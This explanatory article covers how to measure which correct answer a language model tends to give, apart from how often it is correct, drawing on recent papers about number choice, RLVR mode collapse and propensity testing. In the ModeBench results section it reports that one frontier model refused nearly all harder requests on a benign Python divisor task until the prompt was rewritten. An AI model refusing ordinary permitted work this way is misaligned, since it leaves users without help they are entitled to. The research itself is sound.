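# Output policy and output quality in language models: which correct answer a model gives, and whether it is correct

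## What is the difference between output quality and output policy?

The request "Give me a number between 1 and 30" has thirty correct replies, but a language model may give 17 far more often than any other. Output quality is how often the model's reply meets the request, and it is all that an accuracy score measures. Output policy is how the model divides its correct replies among the thirty integers.

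The example comes from *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026), which uses number choice as a simple stand-in for more practical cases. For instance, an AI agent may have two tools that do the same job, or a programmer may ask for a script without naming a language. Such options usually differ a little in usefulness or familiarity, which makes it hard to tell where a preference comes from. Using numbers removes most of these differences. Huang and Liu use "preference" to mean how a model allocates probability among equally valid answers in a particular context, without implying that the model has a wish or feeling.

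Which correct answer a model gives matters beyond a single reply. Hou and Tang (2026) point out in *Many Solutions, One Answer* that many people put the same question to the same few models. If a model always returns the same one of several valid schedules, everyone who asks it sees only that schedule. Someone who asks for several schedules to choose from gains an option only when the model returns a different one.

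Researchers have not agreed on names for the two quantities. Depending on the paper, they write about preferences among valid answers, defaults, solution modes or propensities. In reinforcement learning, "policy" covers everything a system outputs, right or wrong, whereas output policy concerns only the correct outputs.

### A model as a set of probabilities

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculates the probabilities of numbers this way. In a model that writes digits separately, the probability of the reply "17" is the probability that the first token is 1, times the probability that 7 comes next, times the probability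 that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the probability of "1" would include every reply that begins with 1.

For a fixed prompt with no earlier conversation, a model has one probability distribution over replies. A user normally sees a single reply drawn from it, a process called sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each token is drawn. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.94 and 0.06, while a temperature of 2 turns them into 0.67 and 0.33. Greedy decoding skips the draw and takes the most probable token every time. A model that puts 51% on one answer can therefore look identical to a model that puts 99% on it, which is why Huang and Liu warn that a repeated greedy answer does not establish that probability is concentrated.

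Training sets these probabilities. A base model is trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to respond to requests, and Ansari found that this made models choose numbers less evenly in all 15 pairs that allowed the comparison. A later stage, common for mathematics and code, is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model produces answers, a program called a verifier checks them, and training raises the probability of those that pass. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, stress that the reward does not depend on which correct answer the model produced, so the thousandth copy of a familiar solution gets the same reward as a correct solution the model has never produced before.

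### Correctness times share

d'Aliberti and colleagues split the probability of a correct answer into two factors. Let P be the chance that a sampled output is correct. Let q(c) be the share of that correct probability which belongs to a particular correct output c, so that the shares add up to 1. Then:

**probability of correct output c = P × q(c)**

P is output quality and q is output policy. Ansari arrives at the same split under other names: the total probability of a valid number and the distribution over numbers once the answer is valid. One of Ansari's checks shows why both factors are necessary. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was asked for a random integer from 1 to 30 and nothing else, and it complied only about 15% of the time. When it complied, it chose 15 about 58% of the time, so the chance of getting a bare "15" from any one request was under 9%. From that last figure alone, a reader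 could not tell whether the model rarely chose 15 or rarely followed the format.

Suppose that the constraints on a week of shifts leave exactly four valid schedules, and that three models receive the same request many times. Model A is correct 90% of the time, and 97% of its correct answers are schedule 1. Model B is also correct 90% of the time, but its correct answers are spread evenly among the four schedules. Model C also spreads its correct answers evenly, but it is correct only 60% of the time.

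| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Schedule 4 | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 87.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Model B | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Model C | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 40% |

A and B differ only in policy. B and C differ only in quality. On a benchmark A and B tie and C comes last, and under RLVR A and B would earn the same average reward. But a person who happens to want schedule 2, and who simply asks again and again, gets it from C about once in seven requests and from A less than once in a hundred. (Whether A could produce schedule 2 if the facts ruled out the others is a different matter. A small share does not by itself mean a missing ability.)

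Comparisons between two correct answers often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, measured in nats. In model A, schedule 1 is 97 times as likely as schedule 2, which gives log-odds of 4.57 nats. In model B the two are equally likely, so the log-odds are 0. The value is positive when the first answer is more likely and negative when the second is, and doubling the ratio adds about 0.69 nat. Log-odds suit output policy because both probabilities contain P as a factor, so P cancels in their ratio. Models B and C therefore have the same log-odds between any two schedules, despite the 30-point gap in accuracy.

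Log-odds also show how strong a preference is. On one prompt that Huang and Liu examined, the model Qwen3-4B gave 17 a share of 0.596 and 15 a share of 0.404, a margin of 0.39 nat. Adding 0.5 nat to the log-odds of 15 over 17 would reverse that order. The same change in favour of schedule 2 would not alter model A's default, the correct answer it gives most often.

The factorisation depends on a stated standard of correctness, which can be too coarse. d'Aliberti and colleagues caution that a solution may pass the verifier and still be risky or costly to carry out. Suppose schedule 1 satisfies every written constraint but puts one nurse on six night shifts in a row, and the hospital later decides this is unacceptable. If nobody updates the prompt, quality under the new standard falls from 90% for both models to 2.7% for model A and 67.5% for model B. Model A relied heavily on schedule 1, but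 its original quality score didn't show this. Detecting such reliance seems a better reason to look at q than a general preference for variety.

Whether a model should spread its answers evenly depends on the prompt. Huang and Liu's prompt asks for a number, so 17 is a good answer however often the model gives it. Ansari's prompt asks for a *random* number, and Ansari treats an even spread as the right result for a model with no reason to favour any option. A model that always replies 17 to that prompt has the wrong distribution of answers, even though no single answer is wrong.

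### Capability and propensity

The distinction between output quality and output policy is close to an older, broader one in AI evaluation, between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Risk-taking is a propensity, and so is a habit of answering questions without knowing the answer. But propensities of this kind often change how many answers are correct, so they involve both quality and policy.

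Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, a paper from February, give a formal account of how this happens. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many human examinations. Its standard formula for the chance that a test-taker gets a question right is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises as θ passes b. The chance is one half when θ equals b, and it always increases with θ.

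More of a propensity does not always help. One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless system goes for the $500, an overcautious one takes the $10, and both miss the best option. So the authors give each question a band with a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and multiply two curves together, one that rises at the lower limit and one that falls at the upper:

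P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

θ is now the strength of the propensity. The constants A and a′ depend on the width of the band. The authors chose them so that success is certain in the middle of the band, however narrow it is, and close to one half at either edge. If the upper limit moves off to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 and the formula turns back into the ordinary one for ability.

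For example, in one question from the paper's risk dataset, a researcher can apply for a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515 and otherwise nothing. The first is plainly best, and the band for this question runs from −1 to +3 on a scale where −3 is extreme risk-seeking and +3 is extreme risk aversion. With the slope a set to 1, the predicted success rate is about 92% for a model at 0.11 and about 5% for a model at −2.79. Those two positions are estimates for a Qwen 3 model and for Llama 3.2 without any special instructions. The arithmetic is trivial for either model, so under the formula the gap comes from their different risk preferences.

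Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities:

- preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion as against introversion
- ultracrepidarianism, the habit of pronouncing on things one does not know

They wrote deliberately easy multiple-choice questions for each, 1,412 in all, and had GPT-4.1 mark the band for every question using a written rubric. They then had twelve models answer the questions, once with no special instructions and once under each of seven system prompts ranging from extreme bias in one direction to extreme bias in the other. For each model and prompt, they found the value of θ that best fitted the pattern of right and wrong answers.

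For most combinations of model and propensity, the bias estimated from the answers closely tracked the bias requested in the prompt, with a correlation of 0.9 or higher. Some of the exceptions are less serious than their correlations suggest. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model has a correlation of only 0.12 for introversion, but nearly all of the shortfall comes from one prompt. When instructed to be as introverted as possible, the model had an estimated bias of 2.74 toward extraversion.

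The authors conclude from these tests that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently because their propensities differ. The design gives this reasonable support, since a model keeps the same weights whichever system prompt it receives. But part of the result follows from how the test is set up. The prompt for strong risk aversion explicitly instructs the model to override expected value, and answers that do so are scored as wrong, so a model can fail such a question by following its instructions well.

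Propensities also help slightly in a harder test, predicting success on questions that weren't designed around them. A classifier was trained to predict which of 360 reading questions a model would get right, half of them unanswerable from the passage. It first used 18 ratings of the abilities each question demands, and then the band for ultracrepidarianism as well. Adding the band raised the average AUROC from 0.673 to 0.689 for models without an induced bias. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guesswork. On six existing examinations and benchmarks, propensities added 0.019 when the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, with gains in 10 of 12 models. They added only 0.0015 when it had already seen questions from all six.

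Romero and colleagues have since extended the set from four propensities to 28, including temporal discounting and the need for power. They checked agreement on the questions, not on any model's behaviour, by having a second language model use the rubric to place the band for each question. Both ends of the band were within one level of the intended ones for 83% of questions and matched them exactly for 31%.

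Output policy is the part of a propensity that remains once correctness is held fixed. An example in the February paper shows this with one small change. A system that likes red must choose the pot with more money, and the red pot holds $100 while the blue one holds $101. Even a slight preference for red produces a wrong answer. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. If the example is changed so that both pots hold $100, either choice is correct, and the preference for red can be as strong as before without causing a wrong answer.

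In the formula, the band for that last question covers the whole scale, so success is certain for every θ. The method estimates θ only from successes and failures, so the question adds nothing to the estimate, even if the system picks red a thousand times out of a thousand. Detecting the preference requires recording *which* correct answer the system gave.

### Prediction and control

An accuracy score is the total probability a model gives to all the correct outputs. It doesn't show how that probability is divided among them, so model A and model B can both score 90% even though they divide it differently. Studying a model's preferences therefore requires answering two further questions, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to the other.

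The first is whether an observer can predict the choice before the model responds. Even someone who knows that model B gives each of the four schedules in exactly a quarter of its correct replies will guess the schedule in the next one correctly only one time in four. With the same knowledge of model A, they would be right 97 times in 100.

The second is whether someone can change the choice on purpose, through the prompt, further training or an edit inside the model. Model A might give schedule 1 whatever the user asks for, which would make its choice predictable but not controllable through the prompt. Or it might switch to schedule 3 when a user mentions liking early shifts. In both cases, it would give schedule 1 to a user who stated no preference. Conversely, a model that always gives the schedule a user requests may have a default that nobody could have predicted.

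The propensity results contain a real case of this second kind. Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3 both followed instructions about risk closely, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98. Without instructions, Llama 3.2 was strongly risk-seeking (−2.79) and Llama 3.3 was mildly cautious (0.78). We can therefore infer little about how a model behaves without instructions from how closely it follows them.

Hou and Tang therefore test the two separately. Before a model generates anything, they write down which valid solution it should favour, then compare this prediction with its answers. In other experiments, they reorder the possible values in the prompt and check whether the answers shift towards the solution the new order should favour.

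Unlike prediction, control also requires knowing P before and after the change. An instruction that turned model A into model B would change only its policy. An instruction that turned it into model C would produce the same even spread of schedules among the correct answers, but would also make four in ten replies wrong.

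## How is the choice among correct outputs measured separately from correctness?

Two outputs are equally correct only under a stated standard. A schedule can meet that standard and still overwork one nurse. Two programs can pass the same tests even though one is slow and the other has a security hole that the tests don't check for.

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares the proofs that models wrote for 382 competition problems on qualities other than correctness. To measure conciseness, Petrov and colleagues had a strong model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument, then divided the original word count by the new one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as the shortened versions. Another model judged which of two proofs needed less calculation and which was easier to follow. Petrov and colleagues do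 not assume that shorter is better, because an expert may want the compressed argument while a student needs the steps it leaves out.

Two models are compared on a problem only if both solved it. Models that failed a problem often wrote a wrong proof that looked elegant, and counting these proofs would have given weak models undeserved credit for style. To check correctness, a language model compares the final answer with the known one and then looks for gaps in the argument. This check was right on 93.5% of 200 sampled solutions, so a few of the proofs counted as correct are probably wrong.

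### When two correct outputs count as the same solution

Measuring output policy also requires a rule for telling solutions apart. In ModeBench, a benchmark by d'Aliberti and colleagues, a single program, the verifier, both checks correctness and distinguishes solutions. For each output, it returns either "failure" or a label for the solution. Two correct outputs with the same label belong to the same solution mode, however differently they are written.

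| Task | What a correct output does | When two correct outputs are the same solution | Catalogued solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours each point so that linked points differ | Every point has the same colour | 6.3 (4 to 12) |
| Countdown | Combines the given numbers to reach a target | Only the order of added or multiplied terms differs | 4.5 (2 to 8) |
| Python factors | Returns a divisor for each of four numbers | The four divisors are the same | 229 (16 to 1,512) |
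| MathIR | Solves an equation by choosing steps from a menu | The equation passes through the same states | 5 |
| PantryPlan | Allocates ingredients within dietary limits | The set of ingredients is the same, whatever the amounts | 18.2 (8 to 40) |

The last column gives averages and ranges for the easiest of five difficulty levels. The catalogues may omit some solutions that the verifier would accept.

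Different modes are different answers in graph colouring and PantryPlan, but different routes to the same answer in Countdown and MathIR. For example, one MathIR problem starts from x/2 − 9 = −1. A model can add 9 to both sides and then double them, or double first and then add 18. Both routes end at x = 16, and the verifier records them as two modes.

The Python task fits neither description neatly. One problem tests a function on 18, 82, 91 and 93 and accepts any divisor except 1 and the number itself. These numbers have 4, 2, 2 and 2 such divisors, so 32 sets of results are possible. Two programs count as one solution if they return the same divisor for each number, even if their code is completely different.

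These definitions affect how useful variety is. In PantryPlan, variety gives a user different sets of ingredients to choose from. In MathIR, it doesn't help a user who only wants the value of x, though a student might like to see a second method. d'Aliberti and colleagues repeated their analysis with coarser definitions of a mode, and most of the effects of their training method remained. The Python results depended most on the definition.

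Hou and Tang avoid the question of routes by using puzzles whose complete solutions they can list. Some are abstract puzzles that match five entities to five values. Others come from ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house, with clues removed until two to four solutions remain. Even these solutions can be nearly identical, as in one puzzle where the two solutions differ only in whether Eric or Peter loves soccer.

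No program can sort free-form proofs in this way. Petrov and colleagues therefore sample four proofs per problem from each model, discard the incorrect ones, and have a language model group the rest by technique. This extends the measurement to open-ended writing, but the result depends on how the language model groups the proofs. Comparing the words of the outputs would avoid that dependence, but d'Aliberti and colleagues warn that this can count a rewording as a new solution.

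### Why counting distinct answers is misleading

The obvious way to measure variety is to sample K replies and count the different correct solutions. With P for correctness and q(c) for solution c's share of the correct replies, as before, two common measures for independent replies are:

**pass@K = 1 − (1 − P)^K**

**distinct@K = Σ_c [1 − (1 − P × q(c))^K]**

The first is the chance that at least one of the K replies is correct. The second is the expected number of different correct solutions among them. Each reply gives solution c with probability P × q(c), so the term in square brackets is the chance that c appears at least once among the K replies.

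Both measures rise with P, which makes them poor guides to output policy. d'Aliberti and colleagues propose pairwise correct-mode diversity, or PCMD, instead:

**PCMD = 1 − Σ_c q(c)²**

PCMD is the probability that two correct replies give different solutions, since both give solution c with probability q(c)². Its formula doesn't include P. PCMD is 0 if every correct reply gives the same solution, and 1 − 1/m if correct replies are spread evenly over m solutions.

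Suppose a problem has two valid answers. Model D is correct 95% of the time, and 80% of its correct replies give the first answer. Model E is correct 30% of the time, but its correct replies give the two answers equally often.

| | P | Shares | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.95 | 80/20 | over 0.999 | 1.81 | 0.32 | 1.47 |
| Model E | 0.30 | 50/50 | 0.94 | 1.46 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

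Eight replies from D contain more distinct correct answers on average than eight from E, although D has the stronger preference. This is because even D's less common correct answer appears in 19% of all its replies (0.95 × 0.20), while each of E's appears in only 15%. If E were also correct 95% of the time, its even split would give an average of 1.99 distinct correct answers in eight replies.

For someone who plans to collect eight replies and keep the correct ones, distinct@8 is the right measure and D is the better model. But distinct@8 doesn't measure output policy. Neither does distinct@K minus pass@K, which d'Aliberti and colleagues also report as the expected number of solutions beyond the first. That difference is about 0.81 for D and 0.51 for E.

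The last column of the table is the effective number of solutions, 1/(1 − PCMD). A value of 2 means the correct replies are as varied as an even split between two solutions. Hou and Tang divide this number by B, the total number of valid solutions, to get breadth. D's breadth is 74% and E's is 100%. A model that always gives the same answer has a breadth of 1/B, so 50% is the lowest possible breadth on a puzzle with two solutions, but on a puzzle with six it means an effective number of three.

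### What chance does to small samples

These formulas use the true shares, but researchers usually have only a few dozen replies. Even a model with no preference will give one answer more often than another by chance. If it chooses evenly between two solutions 32 times, the more common one will take about 57% of the replies on average, compared with a true share of 50%. With six solutions, the most common one will take about 26%, compared with a true share of 17%. Hou and Tang compare each model's default with this baseline, calculated for the same number of valid replies.

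Chance also affects PCMD. Suppose eight correct replies split six to two between two solutions. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, which is too low on average because squaring the shares in effect allows a reply to be paired with itself. Eight replies form 28 pairs of separate replies, and 12 of those pairs contain different solutions, which gives 12/28, or about 0.43. d'Aliberti and colleagues count only these pairs, which gives the right value on average if the replies are independent.

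The effective number is still biased downwards, and Hou and Tang note that the bias grows with fewer valid replies. A model that chooses evenly between two solutions has a true effective number of 2, but the estimate is on average about 1.9 with 32 valid replies and 1.8 with 8. A change that only makes more replies invalid can therefore look like a loss of variety. When Hou and Tang compared observed breadth with a forecast, they recalculated the forecast for the number of valid replies they actually received.

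PCMD also needs at least two correct replies to the same prompt. Eight replies from model E will include fewer than two correct ones about a quarter of the time, and the prompt's PCMD is then undefined, not zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues leave out averages over fewer than five usable prompts, and they require at least 20 for each method when comparing two training methods.

Their average gives every usable prompt equal weight so that easy prompts, which produce more correct pairs, don't dominate. But they usually average each model over its own usable prompts, so two models' averages may differ partly because the models solved different problems. Petrov and colleagues face the same problem, since weaker models produce correct proofs mainly for easier problems. Comparing two models only on problems that both have solved reduces this distortion.

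### What a fall in entropy can mean

Research on RLVR often tracks entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a model's output is. If an output y has probability p(y), entropy is H = −Σ p(y) log p(y). With base-2 logarithms, an even choice among eight outputs has an entropy of 3 bits. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) shows that entropy can fall during training for several reasons, so a fall does not necessarily mean a loss of variety.

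Let Y be the model's complete output and R the verifier's verdict on it. The uncertainty about the two together is the same whichever one we learn first:

H(Y) + H(R | Y) = H(R) + H(Y | R)

The verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output. Once we know Y there is nothing left to learn about R, so H(R | Y) = 0. Writing out the two possible verdicts on the right-hand side gives:

**H(Y) = H(R) + P × H(Y | correct) + (1 − P) × H(Y | incorrect)**

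The first term is uncertainty about whether the output will be correct, and it is largest when P is one half. The other two are the variety of correct outputs and the variety of errors. The same argument splits the correct outputs further. If Z is the solution mode, then:

**H(Y | correct) = H(Z | correct) + H(Y | Z, correct)**

Here the first term is variety among strategies, and the second is variety in how the model writes out a given strategy.

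For example, suppose a model produces eight outputs with equal probability. Four are wrong. The other four are correct and consist of two strategies, each in two wordings. Three quite different changes would all lower the model's entropy from 3 bits to 2.5:

| | Accuracy | Correct or not | Errors | Strategies | Wordings | Total (bits) | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
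| Fewer errors | 89% | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| One wording per strategy | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| One strategy left | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0 |

The first change is an improvement and the second is probably harmless. Only the third removes a correct strategy, and PCMD falls only in that case. In the "fewer errors" row, the strategy term rises from 0.50 to 0.89 because it is multiplied by P, although the model still divides its correct outputs evenly between the two strategies. So even the strategy part of the total doesn't isolate output policy. Isolating it requires H(Z | correct) before the multiplication.

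Yu and colleagues use a verifier that checks only the final answer, which a model can reach by faulty reasoning. To avoid treating such reasoning as a new strategy, they count strategies only among outputs with correct final answers whose reasoning also appears sound, according to a model-based judge that they checked against human labels.

Training software usually reports entropy as the average uncertainty per token, rather than the entropy of the whole output. Suppose a model chooses evenly between two strategies at its first token, and every later token is certain. The entropy of the whole output is 1 bit regardless of length, but the average per token is 0.1 bit for a ten-token answer and 0.01 bit for a hundred-token answer.

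Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six RLVR methods, and token entropy did not predict which method would be most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its two final models still solved, with greedy decoding, 61% and 71% of MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

Failed outputs had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. This was also true among outputs for the same question, although for two of the models the difference could have been chance. So a model's token entropy can fall just because the model fails less often. The decomposition is exact, but the experiments did not estimate its wording term, and they used one training run per method.

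Yu and colleagues also calculate an effective number of modes, but by exponentiating the entropy of the modes. This gives 1.65 for model D, compared with 1.47 from PCMD. The entropy version gives more weight to rare solutions. Effective numbers from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

### Scored probabilities and counted replies

Researchers can find the shares q(c) by sampling replies and counting them, or by taking the probabilities of a list of candidate answers directly from the model. The second method avoids sampling error and can detect extremely small shares. On one of Huang and Liu's prompts, the number 23 had a share of about 0.0000002, which is too small to find in practice by counting replies.

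For each number n from 1 to 30, Huang and Liu calculate the probability w(n) that the model writes the digits of n followed by something other than a digit. They then divide by the total for all thirty numbers:

**q(n) = w(n) / Σ_k w(k)**

After the division, the scores don't show anything outside the list. The word "seventeen" doesn't count towards 17. A reply of "17.5" does, even though it isn't an integer, because the decimal point isn't a digit and so ends the number. Ansari uses a different rule for where a number ends, and Huang and Liu caution against treating the two sets of scores as interchangeable.

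Whether a candidate's probability includes the end of the reply matters more when candidates differ in length. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) includes the end, as Ansari does for numbers.

*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, instead averages the log-probability over a candidate's tokens to reduce the advantage of short answers. Averaging can change which candidate ranks higher. Suppose one candidate is a single token with probability 0.2 and another is two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, ignoring the probability that the reply ends there. The first candidate is more likely, at 0.20 against 0.15, but its average log-probability is lower, at −1.61 against −0.95. The full probability is the relevant measure for output policy because it determines how often users see each answer.

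A score that compares only two candidates also does not measure how often the model would give either one. In the example above, the first candidate has 57% of the probability that the two share, but the model would give it in only 20% of replies. *Recompute or Reuse?* therefore treats its two-way score as a relative preference rather than a probability over all possible answers.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that two phrasings of the same answer can receive different scores, partly because some words are rarer in the training data. If a researcher scores only one phrasing of each answer, the comparison may reflect a preference for certain wording rather than certain solutions.

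The text before the answer can also change the result. Huang and Liu sometimes let the model write its own opening and sometimes supply the words "The number is". The two methods can produce different shares because each opening gives the model a different context. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) shows how large such an effect can be. It adds up the probability that a model gives to the first tokens of the listed options. On one set of 64 questions, the median total for Phi-3 was 0.93, but it was 0.04 when the researchers first supplied the text that the options had in common and scored what came next.

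A fixed opening can also prevent a model from reasoning before it answers. Hou and Tang tested four models by blocking written reasoning, supplying the start of the final answer and allowing 48 more tokens. The share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points, depending on the model. The test changed several things at once, so the opening alone may not explain the drop. Still, a preference measured under these conditions may be weak evidence of how the model chooses when it can reason first.

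Counts of sampled replies are closer to what users see, but they depend on the sampling settings. On the prompt where Qwen3-4B favours 17 over 15 by about 60% to 40%, both numbers begin with 1, so the choice depends on the second digit. At a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and Liu use for some of their sampled replies, the split would become roughly 64% to 36%. A single reply is even weaker evidence of the underlying preference. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* includes an experiment in which a model assigns a true answer a higher probability than a false one, but sampling still sometimes produces the false one.

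Counting also requires a program that can find the answer in each reply. Hou and Tang's first program for the ZebraLogic puzzles rejected many replies because of spelling or layout. About a third of the answers it called invalid were complete once the program allowed for variant spellings. When the prompt told Qwen3-1.7B to search in a randomly chosen order, validity appeared to fall by 63 to 76 points, but with a revised program the estimated change was 0.1 points. The instruction had changed the layout of the model's answers to one the first program couldn't read.

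The revised program also had weaknesses. Hou and Tang chose it after looking at the replies, and the part that handled layout had failed its acceptance check, making three errors in 60 replies when they had allowed only one. They then froze the program before running the main conditions again. This seems the right response, since a researcher who adjusts the program after seeing the results can influence both P and q.

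### Why diversity needs validity beside it

PCMD and breadth describe only correct outputs, so a model that is nearly always wrong can score well on both. For instance, one small model that d'Aliberti and colleagues tested solved only 27% of its prompts but had a higher PCMD than the average for frontier models, which answered 99% correctly.

When researchers compare a model before and after a change, PCMD can also rise because the model makes more mistakes, even if it attempts each answer as often as before. Suppose a model attempts schedule 1 in 80% of its replies and schedule 2 in 20%, and always succeeds. Its PCMD is 0.32. A new prompt then causes it to fail in three out of four attempts at schedule 1, without changing how often it attempts each schedule. Correct replies are now split evenly between the two schedules, at 20% of all replies each, so PCMD rises to 0.50 while accuracy falls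 from 100% to 40%.

For this reason, Hou and Tang report validity, their name for P, whenever they compare the breadth of answers under different prompts, and they also test whether it stayed about the same. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real change. In an equivalence test, the researchers decide in advance how large a change they would consider negligible, and the test passes only if the data rule out a larger one.

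Hou and Tang chose margins of 3 percentage points in either direction for the abstract puzzles and 5 for ZebraLogic. They ran two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, to rule out a fall or a rise larger than the margin. This is equivalent to requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie inside the margins, so a result with an estimated change of zero still fails if its interval is too wide.

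A clear improvement in validity also fails the equivalence test. When the prompt gave OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter open model, a random search order on the abstract puzzles, its validity rose by 3.7 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 4.9. The result failed because the upper end of the interval exceeds the 3-point limit. It would have passed a test for loss of validity alone. That would be enough for someone deciding whether to use the prompt, but not to show that only output policy had changed, because validity had changed too.

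## Do models settle on one correct answer, and can they still give the others?

Frontier models tend to settle on one correct answer, at least on puzzles that a program can check. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven large models on the first three of ModeBench's five difficulty levels: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered every question eight times. The models answered 99.1% of the questions correctly, but their average PCMD, the chance that two correct replies give different solutions, was only 0.232. Among models with fewer than two billion parameters, the highest PCMD was 0.570, from a model that solved only 27% of its questions.

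The 99.1% is probably the share of questions for which at least one of the eight replies was correct, because that share averages 99.0% across the seven models on the four tasks other than Python. Results on the Python task depended heavily on the prompt. Claude Opus 5 refused nearly every Level 2 and Level 3 request, but answered nearly all of them correctly after the researchers rewrote the prompt. The same rewrite cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy at Level 2 from 59% to 17%.

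None of the seven models varied much. Claude Opus 5 varied least, with a PCMD of 0.142, and DeepSeek V4 Pro varied most, with 0.320. These values correspond to an effective number of 1.17 and 1.47 solutions. (They cover only the 13 combinations of task and level for which every model gave enough correct replies.)

GPT-5.6 Sol usually repeated the same correct answer when given a Level 3 graph-colouring problem several times. All 1,024 of its replies to 128 problems were correct, but the eight replies to each problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average, and 95.1% of pairs were identical. If the model had chosen evenly among the valid colourings, about 19% of pairs would have been identical.

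### What 512 replies to the same question contain

A solution that the model gives one time in twenty could easily not appear in eight replies, so d'Aliberti and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol each of 480 questions 512 times.

| Task | Average number of known solutions | Average number found in 512 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 6.3 at Level 1 | 2.5, 2.6 and 1.7 at Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| MathIR | At least 5 | 1.9, 1.0 and 0.97 |
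| Python factors | 222, 336 and 355 at Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 3.8, 1.4 and 1.3 |
| PantryPlan | 16 to 17 | Between 4.9 and 6.9, depending on the level |

The MathIR average at Level 3 is below 1 because it includes problems that the model never solved. PantryPlan had the least concentrated answers of these tasks, and the model was still finding new ingredient sets late in the run. Going from 256 to 512 replies added 0.6 to 0.7 of a solution in PantryPlan, 0.14 to 0.27 in graph colouring, and almost nothing in the harder MathIR problems.

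A solution that never appears in 512 replies may still have a small probability. A solution with a 1% chance per reply would be missing from a run of this length only about 0.6% of the time, while one with a 0.1% chance would be missing about 60% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that many of the missing solutions are only moderately rare, but the runs are not enough to distinguish very rare solutions from impossible ones.

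The prompt's wording also causes part of the concentration. The usual MathIR prompt contains guidance about the order of operations. With neutral wording on a small set of Level 2 and Level 3 problems, eight correct replies from GPT-5.6 Sol contained about 0.9 more distinct solutions. That is a large increase for a model that had been finding only one, but it still leaves most of the five known solutions unused.

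### Defaults in puzzles and number choice

Hou and Tang found the same tendency in smaller models. They tested Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo and two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss on puzzles designed to make it easy to recognise when a model chose evenly among the solutions. In the prompt, they told the model that any solution satisfying the facts was acceptable.

In one of the abstract puzzles, five entities, E1 to E5, must each take a different value from V1 to V5. A list of exclusions leaves E1 with only V1 or V3, and E1's value determines the rest. If E1 takes V1, then E2 to E5 take V5, V2, V4 and V3, in that order. If E1 takes V3, they take V1, V5, V4 and V2. Both solutions satisfy the exclusions equally well.

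There were 72 abstract puzzles, a third each with two, four and six solutions, and 48 ZebraLogic puzzles. Over 32 requests per puzzle, each model's default took a much larger share of the valid replies than an even choice would produce:

| Puzzles | Default's share, range across models | Expected from an even choice |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract, two solutions | 78% to 88% | 57% |
| Abstract, six solutions | 58% to 72% | 26% |
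| ZebraLogic, four solutions | 65% to 78% | 35% |

These models strongly favor certain correct answers, but they also give others. On the puzzles with six solutions, Qwen3-1.7B's valid replies were about as varied as if they were spread evenly over 2.5 solutions.

Preferences among numbers can be more extreme, and they can differ between related models. Huang and Liu scored the integers from 1 to 30 in three models. Qwen3-4B gave 17 a 0.79 share of the probability, and a later variant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, gave it 0.82. Qwen3-8B split almost all of its probability between 15 (0.53) and 17 (0.47).

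These preferences also seem to depend on the range. When Huang and Liu later asked for a number between 1 and 40, 17 made up only 2%, 0% and 15% of the three models' replies. The comparison is rough because the wordings and the method of measurement also differed from the first test.

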